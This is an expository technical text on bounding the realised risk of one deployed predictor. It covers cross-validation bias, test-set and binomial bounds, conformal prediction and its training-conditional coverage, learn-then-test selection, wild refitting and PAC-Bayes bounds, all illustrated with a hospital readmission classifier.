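Varma and Simon chose the support vector machine's three features afresh for every fold, so the bias came from the tuning alone. To explain it, they calculate that if K parameter values all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For ten values that is 99.9 per cent. The formula requires independent estimates, but scores computed on the same cases are usually correlated. Noise that all the scores share moves them up or down together and doesn't change which is lowest, so the bias comes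 from the noise they don't share.

The remedy is Stone's second layer of omissions, an outer loop that sets aside the cases to be scored and repeats the entire search on the rest. With this loop, the mean error estimate for shrunken centroids on the same kind of data was 54.2 per cent. For the support vector machine, on data where ten features did differ between the classes, the mean estimate was 35.3 per cent, against a true error of 32.0 per cent.

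Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 cases instead of 40. That cannot explain the 54.2 per cent estimate, because on data without signal the true error is 50 per cent at any training size. A likelier cause is that the classes are exactly balanced, so leaving out one case puts its class in the minority, 19 to 20, and tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer, as with the majority rule.

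The result of the outer loop also depends on how the cases are randomly split into folds. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) therefore repeat the whole procedure 50 times and report the mean, lowest and highest results. Because all 50 runs use the same cases, this range shows only the effect of the split and is not a confidence interval.

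### How much training runs differ

Even without a poison record, real algorithms can vary a great deal from run to run. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 50 random training sets of each size and scored them on the same large test set. The networks predicted a distribution for each outcome, and the score measured how well that distribution fitted the observed outcome. Because the test set was fixed, differences between runs reflect differences in realised risk.

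On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, with 100 training cases, the score of a single network typically differed from the mean of the 50 runs by 93.6 per cent of that mean. Only 5.9 per cent of runs came within 10 per cent of it. On simulated robot-arm data, the typical difference peaked at 40.4 per cent with 500 cases, so adding data at first made a single run less representative. With MC Dropout, which averages predictions over random deletions of parts of the network, the typical difference stayed below 20 per cent on both data sets at every size. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the loss used in training, because a modified loss greatly reduced it. One other method occasionally failed to converge on protein data, and with 200 cases these failures raised the typical difference to 560.5 per cent. This is similar to the poisoned algorithm, because a researcher who happened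 to see only successful runs would badly underestimate the average risk.

Changing only the seed isolates one part of this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly on the same data, with different starting values for the added weights and a different order of examples. Scores varied between runs by about twice the benchmark's sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points on 1,000 questions. That margin of error would therefore have been far too small for a claim about the training recipe.

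Other training procedures are much steadier. In *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for organising teams of language-model agents, the average benchmark score varied by at most 0.20 points across three training runs with different seeds, while the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.18 points. All the runs used the same training data, so they don't show how the lead would vary with new data. Repeated evaluations of a finished model show even less, because they involve no training. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three such evaluations of one vision-language model, but the choice of test items was a larger source of uncertainty.

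The training seed matters most when the candidate algorithms perform similarly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares variants of one type of sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Across three training seeds, the same variant won every time on only 9 of 34 metrics, and on another 9 each seed produced a different winner. On the second 9 metrics, a researcher who had trained each variant once would have recommended a different variant depending on the seed.

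## Guarantees for one deployed predictor from held-out data

Suppose the hospital will use its readmission classifier only if it misclassifies fewer than 6 per cent of future patients. Its training algorithm usually produces a classifier with an error rate of 4 per cent, but one run in twenty has an unlucky random seed and produces one with an error rate of 20 per cent. The average risk is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20, or 4.8 per cent, which is below the limit. The hospital still has a one in twenty chance of getting a classifier whose error rate is well above it.

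A hospital that knew the average risk exactly could still conclude very little about its own classifier. If the average is 4.8 per cent, Markov's inequality allows a risk of 6 per cent or more in up to 80 per cent of training runs. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the models from the ten folds come from other runs with their own seeds and fail independently of the deployed model. The hospital can settle the question by testing the classifier itself on 1,000 fresh patients, where a good classifier would make about 40 errors and a bad one about 200.

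### Test-set bounds

Let H be the average loss of a frozen model f̂ on n₂ test cases. With the model fixed, the losses are independent and have mean R(f̂). If they lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|H − R(f̂)| ≥ t | f̂) ≤ 2 exp(−2n₂t²).

For 1,000 test cases, the right-hand side equals 5 per cent when t = √((ln 40)/2,000) = 0.043. The interval H ± 0.043 therefore contains the realised risk with probability at least 95 per cent, whatever the model, the algorithm that produced it and the population.

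Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, so its bound is looser than necessary for a classifier that is rarely wrong. With zero–one loss, the number of errors has a binomial distribution, which gives an exact bound. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would have a probability of at least 5 per cent. The table compares the two methods for a classifier that makes 40 errors on 1,000 test patients.

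| Method | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound | Most errors allowed to certify a risk below 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 8.3% | 7.9% | 21 |
| Exact binomial | 2.9 to 5.4% | 5.2% | 47 |

With the exact bound, a classifier with a true error rate of 4 per cent passes the hospital's test about 88 per cent of the time, while one with a true error rate of 20 per cent almost never passes. With Hoeffding's bound, even the classifier with the 4 per cent error rate would almost always fail. The exact bound is not available for other losses, such as an error measured in days and capped at a maximum, but variance-sensitive inequalities can give tighter bounds than Hoeffding's.

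The 5 per cent is the chance that an unacceptable classifier passes, not the share of passing classifiers that are unacceptable. If an algorithm always produced classifiers with an error rate of 6.1 per cent, few would pass, but every one that did would be above the limit.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) remarks that several researchers have found the hold-out estimate surprisingly difficult to beat. But its guarantee holds only if the hospital deploys the model it tested, not a refitted one. The test patients must also come from the population in which the hospital will use the classifier, and they must not have influenced any step of training. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the trade-off in holding out data for prediction intervals, where more training data make the model more accurate and more held-out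 data bring the coverage closer to its target.

### Conformal prediction sets

When the hospital predicts length of stay, it may want an interval that contains the true stay for 90 per cent of patients. Conformal prediction adds such intervals to any model's predictions. The split version works as follows.

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. For each of n held-out calibration patients, compute the distance between the predicted and the actual stay.
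3. Sort the distances and take the one with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 calibration patients, this is the 901st smallest.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that distance.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their distance is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the calibration distances. The interval therefore contains the true stay with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90 per cent, if ties are impossible. This holds even for a very poor model, though its intervals will be wide.

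The 90 per cent guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both new patients and the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. Training-conditional coverage is the share of future patients whose stays fall inside the intervals that this hospital will use. If we count a miss as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0, marginal coverage is 1 minus the average risk, and training-conditional coverage is 1 minus the realised risk.

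For split conformal prediction with continuous scores, the distribution of the realised coverage is known exactly. Replacing each distance by the share of the population with a smaller distance makes the values uniform between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is then the 901st smallest of 1,000 uniform values, which has a Beta(901, 100) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the law from the same ranking argument. It depends only on the target and the number of calibration cases, as Marques (2023) stresses in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. For a 90 per cent target, it gives:

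| Calibration cases | Distribution of realised coverage | Standard deviation | Coverage exceeded by 95% of calibration samples | Chance of coverage below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.030 | 84.8% | 23% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.009 | 88.4% | 2% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a sample "bad calibration" when its realised coverage is well below the target. The marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution. How often bad calibration happens depends on the distribution's lower tail, which is short with 1,000 cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers that number sufficient for most purposes, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends it because about 96 per cent of the distribution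 then lies between 0.88 and 0.92.

A hospital that wants at least 90 per cent realised coverage, with 95 per cent confidence, can use a higher rank. With 1,000 calibration patients, it takes the 916th smallest distance instead of the 901st, and with 100 patients the 96th instead of the 91st. Vovk proved a simpler but cruder version from Hoeffding's inequality. For n calibration cases and a target miss rate α, the realised miss rate is at most

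α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep the realised miss rate below 10 per cent, the hospital can subtract the square root from its target in advance. With 1,000 cases it would then aim for 93.9 per cent coverage. With 100 cases this recipe fails, because it would require a coverage above 100 per cent.

### Methods that use every record for training

Split conformal prediction trains on only part of the data, and three related methods avoid this. Full conformal prediction adds the new patient to the training data with each possible outcome in turn, retrains the model each time, and keeps the outcomes whose errors are not unusually large. Jackknife+ trains n models, each leaving out one case, and combines their predictions for the new patient with their errors on the omitted cases. CV+ does the same but leaves out one of K folds at a time.

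All three have marginal guarantees, but Bian and Barber (2022) show in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that these do not always hold for the particular predictor that was trained. The table gives the guarantees that hold without assumptions about the algorithm, for 1,000 records and a 90 per cent target.

| Method | Models trained | Guaranteed average coverage | Coverage guaranteed with 95% probability over data sets |
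|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, 500 calibration cases | 1 | 90% | 87.7% |
| CV+, ten folds | 10 | 75.5% | 47% |
| Jackknife+ | 1,000 | 80% | None |
| Full conformal | One per candidate outcome | 90% | None |

CV+ has a training-conditional guarantee, but it is weak at this sample size. With K folds of m cases each, the realised miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m) with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term is small only when each fold is large. In practice, CV+ intervals usually cover the true outcome at least about as often as intended.

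To show how jackknife+ can fail, Bian and Barber construct an algorithm that resembles the parity rule. It assigns each patient a number based on their features, with all numbers equally common. To make a prediction, it adds the new patient's number to those of all the training patients, starting again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed limit. If the final total falls in roughly the first tenth of the range, the algorithm predicts zero. Otherwise it predicts a very large value.

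When jackknife+ leaves out a patient and then predicts for that same patient, the total includes all n patients, so the hand lands in the same place whichever patient is left out. In about one data set in ten, that place is in the first tenth, so every omitted patient gets the prediction zero and the errors look moderate. For a new patient, each model's total includes the new patient's number instead of the omitted patient's. The totals therefore differ, and about nine models in ten predict the absurd value. The resulting interval is far from nearly every real outcome.

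Bian and Barber prove that coverage collapses in this way with probability at least α − 6√(ln n/n). For a 90 per cent target, this bound is positive only above about 38,000 cases, so the theorem alone gives a hospital with 1,000 records no reason to expect such a collapse.

Their simulation is more relevant to smaller samples. They fitted almost unpenalised ridge regression to 500 cases with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 features and a 90 per cent coverage target, repeating each setting 200 times. With 500 features, where the fit is extremely unstable, the intervals from full conformal prediction and jackknife+ missed far more than 10 per cent of new cases in a large share of the runs. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the realised coverage of both methods stayed near the target. Split conformal prediction trained its model on 250 cases, so that model was unstable with 250 features, but its realised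 coverage stayed near the target in every setting.

Bian and Barber suspected that stability would be enough to rule out these failures, and Liang and Barber (2023) proved it in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*. They assume that predictions hardly change when the training set gains, loses or exchanges m cases, where m is large but can be much smaller than n. For a complicated pipeline, the hospital would have to assume this stability without verifying it, given Kim and Barber's limits on testing it, whereas the guarantee for split conformal prediction doesn't require stability.

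Even training-conditional coverage is an average over patients. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an error rate of 5 per cent that is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. Calibrating separately within each group remedies this but leaves fewer calibration cases per group. Separate calibration can't extend to every combination of features. Vovk proves that when the features are continuous, intervals with guaranteed 90 per cent coverage for each feature value must be infinitely long most of the time.

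Weaker statements are still possible. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses Markov's inequality, among other tools, to bound how uneven the coverage can be. For example, if coverage averages 90 per cent across patients, at most a fifth of them can have coverage of 50 per cent or less.

### Controlling the expected loss or the realised risk

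The same distinction arises when the hospital sets a threshold. Suppose it flags every patient whose predicted probability of returning is above the threshold, and wants at most 5 per cent of all patients to return without having been flagged. Raising the threshold never reduces the number of these misses and may increase it.

Conformal risk control, which Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) describe and extend in *Conformal Risk Training*, handles losses that move in one direction like this. With N calibration cases and a loss of at most B, it chooses the highest threshold λ for which

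(B + Σ L_i(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 1,000 calibration patients and α = 5 per cent, the rule allows 49 misses, because (1 + 49)/1,001 is just under 0.05.

That expectation again averages over calibration samples. If the predicted probabilities are continuous, the realised miss rate has a Beta(50, 951) distribution, so it exceeds 5 per cent for about 48 per cent of calibration samples. To make the probability of exceeding 5 per cent at most δ, the hospital needs the stronger guarantee

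P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(λ̂) is the realised risk with the chosen threshold. With δ = 5 per cent, the binomial calculation allows only 38 misses instead of 49. The realised miss rate then averages 3.9 per cent, and the hospital has to flag more patients.

Controlling the expected loss may be enough for a hospital that recalibrates every month, since high and low months offset each other. The overshoot is also usually small with 1,000 cases, because the realised rate has a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. A hospital that sets its threshold once and must stay under a legal limit needs the high-probability guarantee.

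Yeh and colleagues control the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10 per cent. Someone who operates a battery may need this control because they can tolerate a modest average loss but not a few days of very large losses. This tail consists of extreme losses on individual cases, whereas δ concerns unlucky calibration samples.

### Choosing a setting by multiple testing

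The test-set bound applies to one model that the hospital fixed before looking at the test data. If the hospital has twenty versions of the classifier with different settings, it can't pick the one with the fewest test errors and quote the single-model bound. Suppose all twenty have a true error rate just above 6 per cent and make their errors independently. The chance that at least one passes the 47-error test is then about 60 per cent.

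Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) describe a valid alternative, learn-then-test, in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. For each setting, the analyst uses the held-out data to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that the setting's realised risk exceeds α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. In the hospital's case, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true error rate were 6 per cent.

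The simplest correction for testing twenty settings is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5 per cent by 20 and certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most 0.25 per cent. Each unsafe setting then has at most a 0.25 per cent chance of being certified, so the chance of certifying any of them is at most 5 per cent, even if their errors are correlated. To be certified in this example, a setting can make at most 39 errors on the 1,000 patients, or at most 5 if the p-value is based on Hoeffding's inequality.

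With probability at least 95 per cent, every certified setting is safe. The hospital can therefore choose among them by any other criterion, such as the fewest flags, even using the same held-out data. If no setting passes, it has no certified classifier to deploy. Instead, the hospital could use 500 of the patients to choose a setting and test only that one on the other 500. That setting would need an observed error rate of about 4 per cent or lower to pass, so the two approaches are about equally demanding here.

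Fixed-sequence testing can be more powerful. Before seeing the held-out data, the hospital ranks the settings from most to least promising, for instance by their cross-validation scores on the training records. It then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Each test uses the full 5 per cent level, so a setting can make up to 47 errors and still pass. The hospital can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most 5 per cent. But if the first setting in the list fails, the hospital certifies nothing, however good the others are.

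Selection causes the same problem for conformal prediction. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, an analyst chooses whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration data, then calibrates its intervals on the same data. The 90 per cent guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model's errors may be smaller on the calibration cases than on new ones.

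### Reusing a test set

A hospital whose classifier fails the test may want to retrain it and test it again on the same patients. Each retest increases the chance that a bad classifier will pass. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that fifty independent tests, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false discovery, have a 39.5 per cent chance of producing at least one.

How much the hospital must correct for this depends on what it learns from each attempt. If it learns only that the classifier failed, and has fixed in advance what it will try next, there is only one possible sequence of classifiers, so a Bonferroni correction for the planned number of attempts is enough. If it sees the exact number of errors, it can choose a different next classifier for each of the 1,001 possible counts. The number of classifiers it might have tested then grows rapidly with each round, and correcting only for those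 it did test is no longer enough.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that half of all patients return and nothing predicts which. An analyst creates 101 classifiers that guess at random, scores each on the same 1,000 test patients, and reverses every classifier that is wrong on more than half of them. The analyst then combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined classifier is wrong for about 40 per cent of the test patients but half of all new patients. This ten-point gap is far outside Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points because the final classifier was built from the test results.

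Liang and Barber point to adaptive data analysis, which develops valid inferences for hypotheses that analysts choose after seeing the data. This field borrows a notion of stability from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can affect a published result. That notion is usually much stronger than the stability in Liang and Barber's own theorems. A hospital with enough records has a simpler option, which is to set aside a test set that nobody looks at and use it only once.

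### When the population changes

A test on last year's patients gives a guarantee only for similar patients. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of patients who don't return and misses 12 per cent of those who do. If 20 per cent of patients return, its error rate is 4 per cent. On a ward where half return, its error rate is 7 per cent, which is above the limit. If the wards differ only in the share of patients who return, the hospital can bound the two rates separately and recombine them using the new ward's share. This doesn't work if the two rates are also higher on the new ward because its patients are harder to classify.

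Predicted probabilities can become wrong in the same way. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) give a hypothetical example from breast imaging. A model rates a lesion as 70 per cent likely to be in the category "probably benign" and 30 per cent likely to be in a more suspicious one. If the cancer rates in the two categories are 1 and 6 per cent, the lesion has a 2.5 per cent risk of being malignant. The model was trained on data from a population where the categories occur in the ratio 90 to 10. In a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the corrected probabilities are 28 and 72 per cent, and the risk is 4.6 per cent.

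Some methods keep adjusting the intervals as data arrive over time. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With a suitable step size, its long-run coverage approaches the target however the population changes. But Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that this does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. A useless method could achieve exactly 90 per cent long-run coverage by reporting every possible length of stay for nine patients out of ten and an empty set for the tenth.

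Liang and colleagues instead add up the gap at each step between the target coverage and the coverage given all past data. Their algorithms update the calibration set when they detect signs of drift. For models trained in advance, Liang and colleagues prove that the total gap is about as small as any method can achieve, assuming that successive cases are independent.

Using a classifier can change the population. If the hospital gives flagged patients extra care, fewer of them may return, and the records from before deployment no longer describe what happens to them. Humpherys and Jones similarly say that their illustrative event rates apply only as long as the AI system's output doesn't change the patients' care.

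### Prediction error and the cost of a decision

A valid bound on the error rate may reveal little about the harm errors cause. Suppose a missed emergency does as much harm as 100 false alarms, and correct predictions do none. With an upper bound of 5.2 per cent on the error rate, the expected harm per patient is at most that of 5.2 false alarms if every error is a missed emergency, and at most that of 0.052 false alarms if every error is a false alarm.

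Humpherys and Jones show how a decision can go wrong even when the predicted label is the most likely one. In their hypothetical example, a model gives a patient with chest pain a 52 per cent probability of a gastroesophageal cause such as reflux, 18 per cent of muscular pain and 30 per cent in total of three dangerous conditions. Patients with a gastroesophageal cause have a 0.1 per cent risk of death or cardiac arrest within thirty days. Averaging over all the possible causes gives this patient a risk of 5.57 per cent, more than fifty times as high. A system that reports only the most likely diagnosis could therefore lead to an unsafe discharge, even if that diagnosis turns out to be correct.

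The hospital can avoid part of this problem by scoring decisions instead of labels. It assigns a loss to each combination of decision and outcome, rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1, and applies the test-set bound to the average loss. Rare but serious mistakes make this harder. If the worst mistake counts as much as 100 false alarms, Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 corresponds to 4.3 false alarms per patient, so the hospital may need a much larger test set.

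A single average also does not show which patients a clinician should review. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, estimate a model's expected loss for each set of features, either by fitting a second model to the first model's losses or by calculating the expected loss from estimated class probabilities. A hospital could then use the classifier's decisions for patients with low estimated loss and refer the others to a clinician. These estimates are not guarantees for individual patients. The referral rule also changes how the system behaves, so the hospital needs to test the classifier, the rule and the clinicians' decisions together on fresh patients.

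## Bounding realised risk from the training data alone

A test-set bound requires the hospital to hold out records that it could have used for training. With only 1,000 records, the hospital may prefer to train on all of them and still want a guarantee for the resulting model. It can get one by running the training algorithm again on artificial outcomes to measure how closely the algorithm fits noise, or by adding a penalty for the model's complexity to the training error. Both approaches give upper bounds on the realised risk, but a valid upper bound may not show whether a particular model is better or worse than usual.

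### The optimism identity

*Wild refitting for black box prediction* (Wainwright, 2025) introduced a refitting method that targets the realised risk of one predictor. The method applies to regression under squared error with fixed features, so future cases have the same features as the training cases and only their outcomes are new.

Write f*(x) for the mean outcome among patients with features x, which is the best possible prediction, and w_i = y_i − f*(x_i) for the noise in outcome i. The excess risk of the fitted model is

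E = (1/n) Σ (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i))².

The model's risk for new outcomes is E plus the average noise variance. Each training residual is the noise minus the model's own error:

y_i − f̂(x_i) = w_i − (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)).

Squaring this, averaging over the training cases and rearranging gives

E = [ (1/n) Σ (y_i − f̂(x_i))² − (1/n) Σ w_i² ] + 2 Opt,

where Opt = (1/n) Σ w_i (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)).

The bracketed term is the empirical excess risk, the training error of the model minus that of f*. Opt is large when the model's errors correlate with the noise, as happens when it overfits. Wainwright calls Opt the optimism, although the gap between training error and risk is about twice as large as Opt.

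The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every data set, not just on average. For least squares with a correct linear model, Opt averages σ²p/n, and Mallows's C_p adds twice this average to the training error. Wild refitting is instead meant to bound Opt for the data set in hand. If f̂ minimises the training error over a set of functions that includes f*, the bracketed term cannot be positive, so the excess risk is at most 2 Opt.

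### The procedure

The hospital can't compute Opt, because it doesn't know the noise. Wild refitting creates a second problem in which it does.

1. Compute the residuals y_i − g(x_i), where g is a pilot predictor, usually f̂ itself.
2. Multiply each residual by a random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and by a noise scale ρ.
3. Add the results to the fitted values: y_i• = f̂(x_i) + ρ ε_i (y_i − g(x_i)).
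4. Run the training algorithm once on these artificial outcomes, with the original features, to get the refit f•.
5. Compute the wild optimism, (1/n) Σ ε_i (y_i − g(x_i)) (f•(x_i) − f̂(x_i)).

In the artificial data, f̂ serves as the truth, so the hospital can see how far the refit followed the noise. The random signs suit symmetric noise, because flipping its sign at random doesn't change its distribution, even if some patients' outcomes are much noisier than others'.

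The noise scale ρ has to compensate for the residuals being smaller than the noise, because the model has already fitted part of the noise. In least squares with n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, the true optimism averages 0.20, but the wild optimism averages about 0.16 when ρ = 1. For least squares the wild optimism is proportional to ρ, so the two averages agree at ρ of about 1.27, and an upper bound requires a larger ρ.

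### Two theorems and the choice of ρ

Wainwright's theorems concern algorithms that minimise squared error subject to a constraint on the fitted values. Let f† be the predictor the algorithm would produce if the outcomes had no noise, and let ‖f − h‖ be the root-mean-square difference between predictors f and h over the training cases.

One theorem bounds the optimism. Suppose that r is at least ‖f̂ − f†‖, and choose ρ so that the refit lies at a distance of exactly 2r from f̂. If the noise values are independent and symmetric, then for any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t²),

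Opt ≤ wild optimism + (3r + ‖f† − f*‖) · 2t · max|w_i| / √n + pilot error.

The middle term allows for unlucky draws of the noise and the signs. The pilot error has the same form as the wild optimism, but with the pilot's errors, g(x_i) − f*(x_i), in place of the residuals. Wainwright expects the pilot error to be smaller than the wild optimism when the pilot is reasonably accurate. If the noise is not symmetric, the bounds are larger by a constant factor.

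The other theorem bounds the unknown distance ‖f̂ − f†‖. It also requires the algorithm to be firmly non-expansive, a condition that limits how far a change in the outcomes can move the fit. This is always true if the constraint set is convex. Leaving out the remainder terms, the theorem states that for any ρ

‖f̂ − f†‖ ≤ max{ r_ρ, 2 × wild optimism / r_ρ }, where r_ρ = ‖f• − f̂‖.

As ρ increases, r_ρ rises and the ratio falls, so the bound is smallest where they cross. The hospital takes that value as r, then raises ρ until the refit is at a distance of 2r. Each ρ needs only one refit, but finding the right ρ generally takes several.

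For least squares, the crossing is always at ρ = 2 and the final value is always ρ = 4. With 100 cases and 20 features, the resulting bound on the optimism averages 0.63, about three times the true average optimism, and holds in more than 99 per cent of samples.

This calculation leaves out the remainder terms, which are large here. For 95 per cent confidence, the middle term in the bound on Opt is about 1.5 even with the smallest permissible r, more than seven times the optimism itself. The bound on the distance has a remainder of (6 max|w_i|/t)‖f̂ − f†‖², which is useful only if t is more than six times the largest noise value. In this example t would have to exceed 16, and another term, t⁴/n, would then be above 600. The theorems therefore explain the method's form, but they don't guarantee the number it produces from 100 cases. They are better suited to large problems such as images,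 where n is the number of pixels.

### Experiments with curves, motion capture and images

Wainwright first tried the method on noisy observations of a curve, comparing two ways of smoothing them. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared differences between neighbouring fitted values, which suits smooth curves. Total-variation regularisation penalises the absolute differences, which suits curves with a few sudden jumps. The true curve began as a step function with three levels, and Wainwright blurred it by increasing amounts. As the blur increased, the error of the Tikhonov fit fell and that of the total-variation fit rose. The wild estimates, with ρ between 1.0 and 1.4, followed both trends, so they could guide the choice between the methods.

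The motion-capture experiment used 238 frames of a person picking something up, with 41 markers on the body. It aimed to recover the markers' three-dimensional positions from noisy two-dimensional views. The method limits the complexity of the motion through a tuning parameter, the nuclear-norm radius. At a radius of 900 the reconstructed stick figure spun wildly, and at 200 it shrank. Wild refitting with ρ = 1.2 gave a radius of about 330, which produced a good reconstruction.

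Wainwright denoised images with a method built around a neural network and chose its smoothing parameter by minimising the wild estimate of the error. The experiments compared ρ = 1.0, 1.15 and 1.30.

| Noise | ρ large enough for an upper bound | Result of choosing the smoothing this way |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.15 | As good as the best possible choice |
| Heavy-tailed (Student t, 6 degrees of freedom) | 1.30 | Best of the three scales |
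| Much stronger in a central band | 1.30 | Best of the three scales, but short of the best possible choice |

With heavy-tailed noise and ρ = 1.0, the estimate was far too low and sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Wainwright could see which scales were large enough by comparing the estimates with the true image, but a user has no true image. The values that worked are also well below the ρ = 4 that the theory prescribes for least squares. The experiments are good evidence that wild refitting can choose tuning parameters, but weaker evidence that a user can get a valid and reasonably tight bound without knowing the true curve or image. The theorems also don't strictly cover the curve and image methods, because these add a penalty to the squared error instead of imposing a constraint.

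### Other losses and new features

A hospital that predicts readmission needs a different loss, and its future patients will have new features. Later papers address these two limitations separately.

*Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) extends wild refitting to smooth, strongly convex losses. The method perturbs the derivative of the loss instead of the outcome, which is equivalent for squared error. It also refits twice, with perturbations in opposite directions, so the noise need not be symmetric. Under further conditions, Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that the pilot error is at most a constant multiple of the wild optimism, a bound Wainwright had argued for only informally.

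The bound gains a factor of β/α, where β and α are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. This factor is 1 for squared error. For logistic loss, as a function of the predicted log-odds, it is about 25 if the predicted probabilities stay between 1 and 99 per cent. The analysis still requires fixed features and does not cover zero–one loss, which has no useful derivative. The paper reports no experiments.

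A bound for fixed features can be too low for new patients, because the in-sample error of least squares is on average below its risk on new cases. In *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a bound for new features under squared error. They also replace the full-size refit with many refits on small random subsets, to make the method practical for large models. In one experiment, a neural network learned a sine curve from up to 4,000 cases. With 4,000 cases, each refit used 144, and 30 rounds of two refits gave a fairly tight bound on the excess risk when ρ was well chosen. A small transformer network trained on up to 8,000 cases gave similar results.

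The bound in these plots included only the wild optimism. The theorem multiplies this by four times the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of the features. If the most common ages are three times as common as the rarest, the factor is 12. The theorem also adds a term for the random choice of subsets. With 30 rounds and a δ of 5 per cent, that term is about 15rτ before the multiplication, where τ is the largest possible noise value. The excess risk at the training features is at most r², and r is normally much smaller than τ, so the added term is far larger than the quantity it helps to bound. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe the dependence on the density ratio and the number of features as a genuine weakness.

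### Uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality fails for the training error because the algorithm chose the model by looking at the same data. A uniform-convergence bound gets round this by holding for every model the algorithm could have chosen. Suppose the algorithm picks one of M classifiers that the hospital listed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality with Bonferroni's correction, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list satisfies

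R(f) ≤ training error of f + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The chosen classifier is on the list, so the bound applies to its realised risk. With 20 classifiers, 1,000 records and δ = 5 per cent, the margin is 5.5 percentage points.

Most algorithms choose from infinitely many models, so the standard theory replaces M with a measure of how flexibly the models can label data, such as the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 20 features and an intercept have a VC dimension of 21. For 1,000 records, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's classical inequality then gives a margin of 98 percentage points. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful, and the literature calls such bounds "vacuous".

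The problem is much worse for large networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the classical measures, and many bounds based on a network's weights, are often vacuous for language models. Litman and Guo likewise call uniform-convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale. They derive a training objective for the risk on new data that needs no validation set, but the derivation equates expectations over training sets, so the objective concerns average risk and gives no guarantee for the particular network that training produced.

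### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bound for a list of classifiers treats them all alike. PAC-Bayes bounds let the hospital give some of them more weight before it sees the data. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a term for guarantees that hold with high probability, with the Bayesian idea of a prior. In general, these bounds apply to a random choice among predictors, but for a single predictor they take a simple form. Let P(f) be the prior weight of f, with weights that add up to at most 1, and let T be its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

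kl(T ‖ R(f)) ≤ [ ln(1/P(f)) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ] / n,

where kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The upper bound on the realised risk is the largest R(f) that satisfies the inequality. The term ln(1/P(f)) is the price of complexity.

A natural prior gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions, roughly 2^(−b) for a model that takes b bits to write down. The hospital can keep the description short, even for a network with billions of weights, by starting from an existing network and training only a small set of added weights, called an adaptor. It then has to describe only the adaptor. This works only if nobody used the hospital's records to build the original network.

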